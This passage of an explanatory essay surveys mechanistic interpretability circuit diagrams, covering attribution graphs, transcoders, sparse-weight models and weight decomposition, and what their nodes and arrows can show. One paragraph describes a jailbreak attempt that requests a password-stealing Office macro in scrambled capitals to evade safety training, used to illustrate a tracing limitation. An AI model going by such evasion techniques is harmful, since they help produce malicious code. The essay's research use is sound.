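# What mechanistic interpretability circuit diagrams can and cannot explain about neural networks

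## What a circuit diagram of a neural network shows

A circuit diagram shows how part of a trained neural network turns an input into an output. Boxes, called nodes, represent pieces of the computation, and arrows represent the influence of one piece on another. The diagrams come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour from its internal activity and its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Researchers need these explanations because engineers design only the training procedure. Training sets the millions or billions of weights, and nobody writes down what the resulting arithmetic is for.

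A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, produces one particular behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark or making a verb agree with its subject. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, in which the nodes are components or internal representations and the edges are flows of information between them. In practice, researchers use the word for drawings of quite different things, and what a reader can conclude from a diagram depends heavily on what it depicts.

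### The network underneath

Most recent circuit diagrams describe transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text and scores each piece of text that could come next.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 50,000. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that the network learned for it in training. From then on the network keeps one running vector at each token's position, and every layer adds something to it. This running total is the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After *L* layers the stream at a given position is

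$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and the other terms are what the two kinds of layer, attention and MLP, have added.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several attention heads working in parallel. At every position a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, takes part of the residual stream from each, and adds the weighted mix to the stream at its own position. The output of one head at position *i* is

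$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, the *W*s are learned matrices, *d* is the size of the head's internal vectors, and softmax is a function that turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the formula contains two separable operations. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ (query and key) determine which positions the head reads from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ (value and output) determine what it copies from them.

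Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one position at a time. An MLP layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the residual stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the activations of the layer's neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

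After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Circuit researchers often try to explain the difference between two logits, such as how far the logit for "are" exceeds the logit for "is" after "The parents".

The residual stream is a sum, so the input to any later component can be split into contributions from earlier ones, and each contribution can be drawn as an arrow. But the softmax and the neurons' activation function inside these components are nonlinear. Their outputs aren't proportional to their inputs, so a component's output can't be split among the earlier components in the same way.

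### Neurons, features and ablations

Single neurons are the obvious candidates for nodes, and some are easy to understand. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found families of neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. They also found one neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. They make wiring hard to read because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

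One circuit in the same network suggested an explanation. A middle layer contains a neuron that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its input area and car windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this arrangement superposition. It saves neurons and causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. It is possible because a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

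In these diagrams, a feature is a direction in the network's activity that researchers treat as representing one concept. It may match a single neuron or combine many. Its strength on a given input is how far the activity points in that direction. To find features, researchers usually train a second network to express the activity as a sum of a few directions from a very large set.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise even when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. The case against using neurons as nodes has also weakened. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. About 200 MLP neurons reproduced the behaviour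 almost perfectly, and a circuit built from learned features needs about as many nodes. Neurons did much worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the MLP layer's output, after the second matrix, instead of the neurons' own activity. A small circuit is easier to study, but each neuron in it may still respond to several things.

Researchers test whether a part matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activity with another value, running the network again and comparing the outputs. The replacement may be zero, the part's average activity over many texts, or its activity on a different input, such as "The parent" in place of "The parents". Zero is the simplest choice but can push the network into a state it never enters in normal use. Researchers can ablate everything outside a proposed circuit to see whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, or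 ablate the circuit itself to see whether the behaviour depends on it.

### Three kinds of drawing

Some diagrams redraw the whole computation exactly. Elhage and colleagues did this for a toy transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers. Multiplying out its matrices turns the network into a sum of separate paths from input tokens to logits:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\,t_i + \sum_{h}\sum_j A^{h}_{ij}\;W_U W_O^{h} W_V^{h} W_E\,t_j$$

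where $t_j$ marks which token stands at position *j*, $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, $W_U$ turns vectors into logits, and *h* runs over the heads. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can capture no more than which tokens tend to follow which. Each remaining term involves an earlier token, the current token and a candidate for the next one. A head might raise the score of "mind" after "keep … in", for example, or of "bay" after "keep … at".

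The equation implies an error that would be hard to guess from the model's outputs. The head's attention to "keep" depends on "keep" and the current token, and what it then adds to the logits depends on "keep" and the candidate. These two factors multiply, so a single head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found such errors often in trained heads. Another head could offset the error, but this head cannot avoid it on any text. We can be certain of this because the redrawing leaves nothing out, which also makes the redrawing very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the table of what one head copies has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to hold in mind.

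Other diagrams show a circuit made of the network's own parts. For example, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task when every other node was frozen at its average activity. The resulting circuit had 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw completely, and each edge was an actual weight in the network.

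The mechanism has two steps. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive after either kind of opening quote, and a second neuron is positive after a double quote and negative after a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing quote gets the higher logit. Removing these few nodes from the otherwise intact model badly damages its performance on the task.

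The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit includes only 9 of them. Some of the nodes also represent other things elsewhere in the training text. The diagram therefore describes only how the model does this task when the rest of the network is held at its average activation. Such circuits are this small partly because of the unusual training. In ordinary models of similar quality, Gao and colleagues needed circuits roughly 16 times larger.

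The third way is to train a replacement model, a more readable network that imitates parts of the original, and draw the diagram from that. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, replacing its MLP neurons with 30 million learned features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". The diagram, called an attribution graph, shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer on this one prompt. The researchers simplified the graph by hand, merging related features into boxes called supernodes. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both routes lead to "say Austin". "Dallas" also links directly to the answer.

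An intervention on the real model supported the middle step. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The replacement model does not always behave like the original. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested their best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model. Its most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts, a set that excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. To correct the mismatch on a particular prompt, the method adds error nodes, which supply whatever the replacement failed to reproduce but do not explain it. It also fixes the attention weights at the values they had in the original. The outputs then agree exactly on that prompt, but because the corrections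 guarantee this agreement, it is weak evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues also report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### From vision circuits to attribution graphs

Research on circuits began with image models. In the essays that the online journal *Distill* published in 2020 and 2021 as follow-ups to *Zoom In*, a node was usually a neuron and an edge was a weight that could be read directly from the network. The connections into a curve detector, for example, form a curve of positive weights, so the neuron responds when simpler detectors fire along the matching arc. A larger circuit detects dog heads. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other and then join in neurons that respond to both. Olah and colleagues set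 the demanding standard that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits the weights.

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues extended circuit research to language models with an exact analysis. In transformers with two attention layers, they found induction heads, which locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. An induction head works only in combination with a head in the previous layer, which marks each position with the token that precedes it. Researchers then isolated circuits of attention heads in larger models for particular tasks, such as identifying which person in a sentence receives an object.

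MLP layers were harder to analyze this way, largely because of polysemantic neurons. In response, Anthropic's interpretability team published a study of superposition in small models on its site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, in September 2022. In October 2023 it published a method for extracting large numbers of readable features from a one-layer transformer. By mid-2024, researchers had extracted features from models with billions of parameters. The attribution graphs published in March 2025 connected such features into diagrams of a commercial model's computation.

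Anthropic released the software in May 2025, announcing it in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, and by August users of the public site Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 graphs. An overview published there by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, with contributors from five organisations, reported that a much smaller Google model, Gemma 2 2B, also represents "Texas" as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". The overview called the graphs "execution traces", meaning that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. The research group OpenMOSS has since added readable attention nodes to the Dallas graph, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention (OpenMOSS)*. Arora and colleagues traced the same kind of question through ordinary neurons and found small groups of them that map a city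 to its state.

Circuit diagrams still look much as they did in 2020, but their symbols have changed meaning. An arrow then represented a weight in the network, which applied to every image. In an attribution graph, an arrow represents a contribution calculated inside a stand-in model for a single prompt, and it connects boxes that a researcher may have assembled by hand. Readers therefore need to know what the nodes and arrows of a given diagram mean and how to check them against the original network. It is harder to establish whether a diagram ever shows limits on what the model can do. The toy model's equation rules out certain behaviour on every text, but it is far from clear that a missing arrow in the Dallas graph rules out anything. Diagrams also depend heavily on conventions, such as which features to merge and which arrows to drop, so some researchers have proposed formal diagram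 languages with exact mathematical definitions. Even if every definition is sound, the conventions could remain just as arbitrary.

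## What the nodes stand for

Before drawing a circuit, researchers have to choose its nodes, and the network doesn't determine that choice. Its activity at one position is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and there are endless ways to divide it into parts.

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) explains why the division matters by comparing a trained network to a compiled computer program, in which only machine instructions remain and the programmer's variable names are gone. The weights correspond to the instructions and the activations to the contents of memory. An instruction to add 5 to *x* and store the result in *y* means little to someone who doesn't know what *x* and *y* represent. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects another, so interpreting the weight requires interpreting both activations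 first.

A program's memory is too big to interpret as a whole, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with its size. Reverse engineers therefore split it into variables they can understand separately. Olah argues that interpretability researchers must split activations in the same way, except in special cases such as the attention-only toy model, whose equation needs no intermediate variables.

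The argument shows why variables are needed, but not that every network can be broken down into them. Unlike a compiled program, a network never had source code with real variables in it. Olah also concedes that "feature", the usual name for such a variable, is hard to define. Defining a feature as any property that people can articulate rules out features that humans don't understand. If any function of the input counts, then a detector for cars and cats together is as good a feature as a detector for cars. Olah prefers to call features the independent units that make up a representation, but admits that this is vague. Each method for choosing nodes replaces this definition with its own technical criterion.

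### Neurons and attention heads

A neuron node holds the output of the neuron's activation function, which is one number per token position. The researcher chooses little beyond the layer and the point of measurement. There is some reason to hope that neurons line up with concepts, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives these directions a role that other directions in the same space lack. However, many neurons are polysemantic. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the strong activations, which are easier to interpret, and set the rest to zero. These thresholded neurons did substantially worse than learned features, both at reproducing the model's activity and on automated interpretability ratings.

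A node for an attention head stands for a set of attention weights and the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at each position, which is much more than a single number. Treating the head as one node assumes that it has one function. But engineers fix the number of heads before training, and nothing in training assigns a separate function to each.

A node for a single attention head can leave out part of a mechanism that several heads share. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in one layer of a small four-layer language model. One head in that layer attends mostly to the preceding token, and a conventional diagram would label it the previous-token head. The researchers split the layer's query and key matrices into simpler pieces and found one pair of pieces that produces this attention in several heads at once. When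 they removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had shown a moderate or strong amount of it.

### Features from a second network

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to rebuild the activity at one place in the original model from a small number of active features. If $x$ is the activity vector at that place, the autoencoder computes

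$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that replaces low values with zero. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. A node holds one entry, $f_i$, at one token position. It is the amount of feature *i*'s direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) that goes into the reconstruction. The researchers choose where to take $x$ from, how many features to allow and how heavily to penalise activity.

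These features describe what the activity represents but not how the network computed it. Suppose one feature is active just before an MLP layer and another just after it. Thousands of nonlinear neurons lie between them, so the effect of the first on the second depends on everything else that enters the layer.

A transcoder avoids this problem by approximating the MLP layer itself. It uses the same two equations, but it takes the layer's input and is trained to reproduce the layer's output. This makes the effect of one transcoder feature on a later one much simpler to calculate. However, the node then stands for an intermediate value in a different calculation that gives roughly the same result, and the original network may not compute that value at all.

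Ordinary transcoders also clutter the diagram. Researchers train a separate one for each layer, and Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) note in *CLT-Forge* that similar features often appear in several layers. A single concept then takes up several nodes.

### Cross-layer transcoders and error nodes

The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Ameisen and colleagues define it by

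$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is an approximation of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$. JumpReLU returns zero for any value below a threshold and leaves higher values unchanged. Each node represents one entry of $a^{\ell}$ at one token position. A feature in layer 3 has a separate decoder vector for layer 3 and each later layer, so a single node can represent effects on many layers.

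Training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\sum_{\ell}\left\|\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\right\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises active features, where *N* is the number of features per layer and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all of feature *i*'s decoder vectors. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a fairly active one, and the penalty approximates the number of active features. The formula includes the decoder's length because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the activities and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

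The researchers set $\lambda$, *c* and *N*, generally aiming for a number of active features per token in the low hundreds because early trials suggested that this produced readable graphs. So the number of nodes reflects what a person can understand as well as what the model does.

The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer research model had 10 million features. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, and an average of 88 features were active per token. The 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7% and 235 active features per token. A ten-token prompt to Haiku would therefore start with about 2,350 active features before pruning.

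Cross-layer features make graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from ordinary transcoders contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph reduced them all to features in the first layer. But the longer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other from layer to layer, and the shorter graph doesn't show this loop. If the original model also has this loop, the shorter graph is easier to read because it leaves out part of the mechanism.

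Training never produces a perfect copy of the MLP outputs, so error nodes make up the difference. Each prompt has one error node per layer and token position, which holds the vector $y^{\ell}-\hat{y}^{\ell}$. Adding this vector back restores the real MLP output exactly. Error nodes have no labels. They can have arrows leading out, since the missing part affects later features, but none leading in, because the method doesn't explain where the missing part came from.

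The error on a particular prompt can differ greatly from the average. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for a password-stealing Office macro, written in scrambled capitals to get past the model's safety training. Haiku refused. In the graph, almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node, probably because the prompt looked so unlike typical ones. The researchers therefore could not trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. This is a problem for safety research, where unusual prompts are often the ones that most need explaining.

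### Labels, splitting and supernodes

After training, each feature has only an index number. To label it, researchers read the passages where it is most active, look at which output tokens it promotes and check which other features it connects to. Many features in early layers respond to a particular input word, and many in late layers promote a particular output word. Both kinds are easy to label. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract, and labelling them takes more judgement.

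Addition is a rare case where researchers can check the labels, because there are only 10,000 problems of the form *a* + *b* with both numbers between 0 and 99. Ameisen and colleagues charted a feature's activity on all of them. They had thought, based only on ordinary text, that the feature meant a sum ends in 5. The chart showed that it is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

Labelling the "6 + 9" feature "ends in 5" would have changed the explanation. An "ends in 5" feature represents part of the answer, while a "6 + 9" feature is one entry in a lookup table that leads to the answer. No feature can detect a sum in general directly from the two numbers, because it only adds a contribution from each number and activates if the total passes a threshold. Suppose 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both pass it. The same four contributions also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those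 pairs must pass it too, though neither adds up to 5. With the wrong label, the diagram could have shown a calculation in one step that needs at least two. Nobody can check the label "harmful request" by charting the feature's response to every possible input.

A convincing label is also weak evidence that the network uses the feature. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

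Even correct labels can be at the wrong level of detail. Graphs for Haiku often contain a box such as "say Austin", which suggests that a single feature makes the model produce the word. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". They found no feature that was active on all twelve, only features that each covered some of the prompts. Features also became narrower as the transcoder grew, an effect called feature splitting. The breadth of a node therefore depends partly on the size of the transcoder.

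Feature absorption is a related problem, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. The general feature may end up representing something like "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles". A reader who sees no "U.S. city" node in a graph about New York might conclude that the model didn't use the fact that New York is a U.S. city, when a New York feature had replaced the general one.

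Researchers work around splitting by merging features into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and asked it to complete the abbreviation. Three features responded to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D matters for this prompt, and all three led to the same later features, so the researchers' decision to merge them seems reasonable. In other cases they grouped features that were active in similar contexts or promoted similar outputs, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. They also tried clustering algorithms, but none produced all the groupings they needed.

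Other supernodes are harder to defend. In a graph explaining why a model says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, the Michael Jordan supernode includes features for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. The researchers did not measure how coherent their groupings were and left readers to judge. The features in a group can also change from prompt to prompt, so two boxes with the same label in different graphs may share few features or none.

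### Training the network to be readable

Gao and colleagues avoided learned features by training networks with sparse weights. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, and the training also kept about three-quarters of activations at zero. A node in one of their circuits is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer takes a value from one dimension of the residual stream or adds a value to it. Each node holds a number that the network itself computes, so the diagrams need no error nodes.

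The size of a node's value can matter, as well as whether it is zero. For example, one circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an open-bracket signal over the preceding text, and one dimension of the residual stream holds the result, which is larger when the nesting is deeper.

The drawing of this circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the circuit is less self-contained than the quotation-mark circuit. Its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues left out 11 more attention channels and 48 neurons, which add another 1,217 connections. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. In the more complex circuits, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

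Sparse models have more readable circuits, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Widening the network while holding the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a problem in November 2026. Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce a frontier model.

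Researchers have also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activity between the two. In one test, they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. A sparse model used this way is another replacement model, and researchers have to check how well it matches the original.

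A follow-up asked whether a single weight in these networks has a meaning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules describing those places, such as "after an opening quotation mark". To score a rule *f*, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

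$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_{\varnothing} - \text{CE}_0}$$

CE is the model's prediction error. It is $\text{CE}_0$ for the intact model, $\text{CE}_{\varnothing}$ with the weight removed everywhere, and $\text{CE}_f$ with the weight restored only where the rule applies. A rule passed only if restoring the weight where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the increase in error caused by removing the weight, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%. A rule that applied to more than half of all positions failed.

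When the rules were tested on the text they were based on, 37% of the sampled nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed, compared with 12% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model. On ten fresh samples of text, under a stricter standard, the rates fell to 15% and 0.4%. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the sparse model's nonzero weights still have no short description that passes the stricter test. The rules that do pass describe when a weight matters, but not what it contributes.

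### Pieces of the weights

Weight decomposition keeps the ordinary network and divides its weights instead of its activity. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

and uses the pieces as nodes. Each piece measures how far the incoming activity points along $v_c$ and adds that amount of $u_c$ to the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.

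*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out three conditions for methods that split a network's weights into pieces. The pieces must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that an early version of this approach largely separated the mechanisms of toy networks, though only after much tuning.

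Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach to a complete language model, the four-layer one with the shared previous-token mechanism. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces across its 24 weight matrices. About 10,000 were used, with an average of 205 in use at each token position.

A piece can be "active" in two senses. Its activation, $\|u_c\|\,v_c^{\top}x$, measures how strongly the incoming activity $x$ engages it. Another trained network estimates its causal importance, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the output depends on it. The two can differ widely. One piece of a query matrix responds strongly to most verbs like "is" and "seemed", but it usually matters only after a word such as "it" or "there", because a matching piece of the key matrix responds only then. A diagram based on activation would include this piece for "she was", but one based on causal importance would usually leave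 it out.

The training procedure discourages splitting one mechanism into several pieces. The output has to stay nearly the same when pieces marked as unimportant are switched on or off in any combination, including those a search finds would change it most. If training replaced one real mechanism with ten narrow copies and marked only one as important at a time, switching on the other nine would add similar outputs to the correct one and change the result.

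Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by varying the number of available pieces eightfold. The number in use, by a slightly different count, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the number available. This is probably the best evidence so far that a set of nodes can reflect the network more than the number of pieces the researcher makes available. But it comes mainly from small models, and the protection is incomplete. The decomposition held up fairly well against about 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations but failed badly at 160.

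A forum post announcing the work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, described the approach as more or less ready for larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It points out that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and that one can't tell from the weights alone which decomposition matches the network's mechanisms. Its method therefore ties each piece of the decomposition to a feature of the network's activity, and the piece and the feature switch on and off together.

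The developers of a rival method compared it with Bushnaq and colleagues' method on one matrix from each of three models. Each method splits a matrix into pieces. A language model saw four passages that activated a given piece and one that activated a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. On the matrix from Gemma 2 2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with the rival method's pieces and 20% of the time, the rate for guessing, with those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method. The rival method also had a clear advantage on the largest model, Qwen-3-8B. The comparison is far from decisive, because the rival method's developers ran it and it covers only one matrix per model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decompose a whole network together.

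Cao and colleagues also show that an ordinary transcoder is a special case of weight decomposition in their framework, so the distinction between dividing activity and dividing weights is less sharp than it looks. Their own method still involves choosing how many pieces are active on average, which they set at 32 per token.

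## What the arrows stand for, and what is left out

Two diagrams with identical boxes can use their arrows for different quantities. In an attribution graph, an arrow's weight is the amount that one node adds to another on a single prompt. In a circuit built from the network's own parts, an arrow usually marks a connection that changes the output when researchers ablate it. They can calculate a contribution by multiplying numbers from one run of the network, but measuring an ablation effect requires a second run with the connection altered.

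### Arrows as contributions

Ameisen and colleagues define the weight of an arrow from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* as

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activity on the prompt, and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much the target's input rises for each extra unit of that activity. To calculate $w_{s\to t}$, the researchers freeze the attention weights and the divisors that normalisation uses to rescale the residual stream before a layer uses it, keeping both at their values on this prompt.

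Freezing makes the arrows add up. A feature's input $h_t$ is the dot product of its encoder vector $e_t$ with the residual stream $x$ at its layer and position, and $x$ is the sum of everything that earlier nodes sent there. A head with fixed attention weights only multiplies what it carries by a fixed matrix, and a fixed divisor only rescales it. So if the source writes $a_s$ times its decoder vector $d_s$, the target's position receives $M_{s\to t}\,a_s d_s$, where the matrix $M_{s\to t}$ adds up every route through attention heads and the residual stream. Writing $w_{s\to t}$ for $e_t^{\top} M_{s\to t}\,d_s$ gives

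$$h_t = e_t^{\top}x = \sum_s e_t^{\top} M_{s\to t}\,a_s d_s = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t} = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Token embeddings and error nodes contribute to the sum in the same way. For a cross-layer feature, $w_{s\to t}$ includes a term for each layer that the feature writes to before the target. $M_{s\to t}$ excludes routes through an MLP layer, because the features that replace that layer have their own arrows.

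The values of the arrows into a feature add up to its input, but the feature is active only if that input exceeds a threshold. An arrow that supplies half of the input can therefore account for all of the activity. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 2 receives 1.5 from one source, 2 from another and −0.5 from an error node. Its input is 3, which exceeds the threshold, so its activity is also 3. Without the first source, the input would fall to 1.5 and the feature would switch off.

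Each arrow also shows only the direct effect of one node on another. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced how Qwen-3 models choose "an" over "a" after "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter model, "accountant" features activate features that promote the right article. Changing the "accountant" features had a much weaker effect on the article when the researchers froze all the other features, which means that much of the influence passes through other features, along chains of arrows. The researchers describe the arrow values as exact, but only for the given attention patterns and normalisation.

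### Arrows as ablation effects

When a circuit's nodes are the network's own components, an edge can run from any attention head or MLP layer to any later one. Ablating an edge replaces what one component sends to another but not what it sends to the rest, whereas ablating a node changes what all later components receive from it.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits by working backwards from the output and ablating each edge in turn. If *C* is the set of edges still in the circuit, the algorithm keeps edge *e* when

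$$D(M,\,M_{C\setminus e}) - D(M,\,M_{C}) > \tau$$

$M$ is the intact network and $M_C$ is the network with every edge outside *C* ablated. *D* measures how far apart their output probabilities are, and the researcher sets the threshold $\tau$.

Unlike contributions, these effects need not add up to a meaningful total. If two heads do the same job, ablating one may change little because the other still does it. The algorithm then drops the edges of whichever head it tests first and has to keep the other's, so the order of testing determines which head appears in the diagram.

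### What a missing arrow can mean

The absence of an arrow has several possible causes:

- The source has no influence on the target.
- The source has some influence, but less than the researchers' cut-off.
- The source influences where an attention head looks, and the graph treats attention as fixed.
- The source or the target is inactive on this prompt, perhaps because another feature suppressed it.
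- The influence passes through an error node, which has no incoming arrows.

An arrow may be missing because one component doesn't influence another, which is a fact about the network alone. It may also be missing because of the prompt or how researchers built the diagram, and a reader can't tell from the drawing which cause applies.

### Frozen attention

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, arrows run from features for the word "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the output. These arrows are correct but explain very little. The model presumably uses induction, in which an attention head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The first "Aunt" affects where the head attends, but the graph has no arrow for that effect.

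Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question and left out how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. They report many prompts on which frozen attention makes the graphs "essentially useless".

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to fill this gap. Before the softmax, a head's score for reading from position *k* while at position *q* is, up to a constant, $x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k$, where $W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$. Sparse autoencoders split each residual stream into features with activities $a_i$ and directions $v_i$, plus a remainder. Multiplying out gives

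$$x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_i\sum_j a_i^{q}\,a_j^{k}\;v_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_j + \text{terms involving the remainders}$$

Each term in the double sum belongs to a pair of features, one at the position doing the reading and one at the position being read. An ordinary arrow can't represent such a term because it has only one source. The method also divides each ordinary arrow among the heads that carry it. The share of head *h* is

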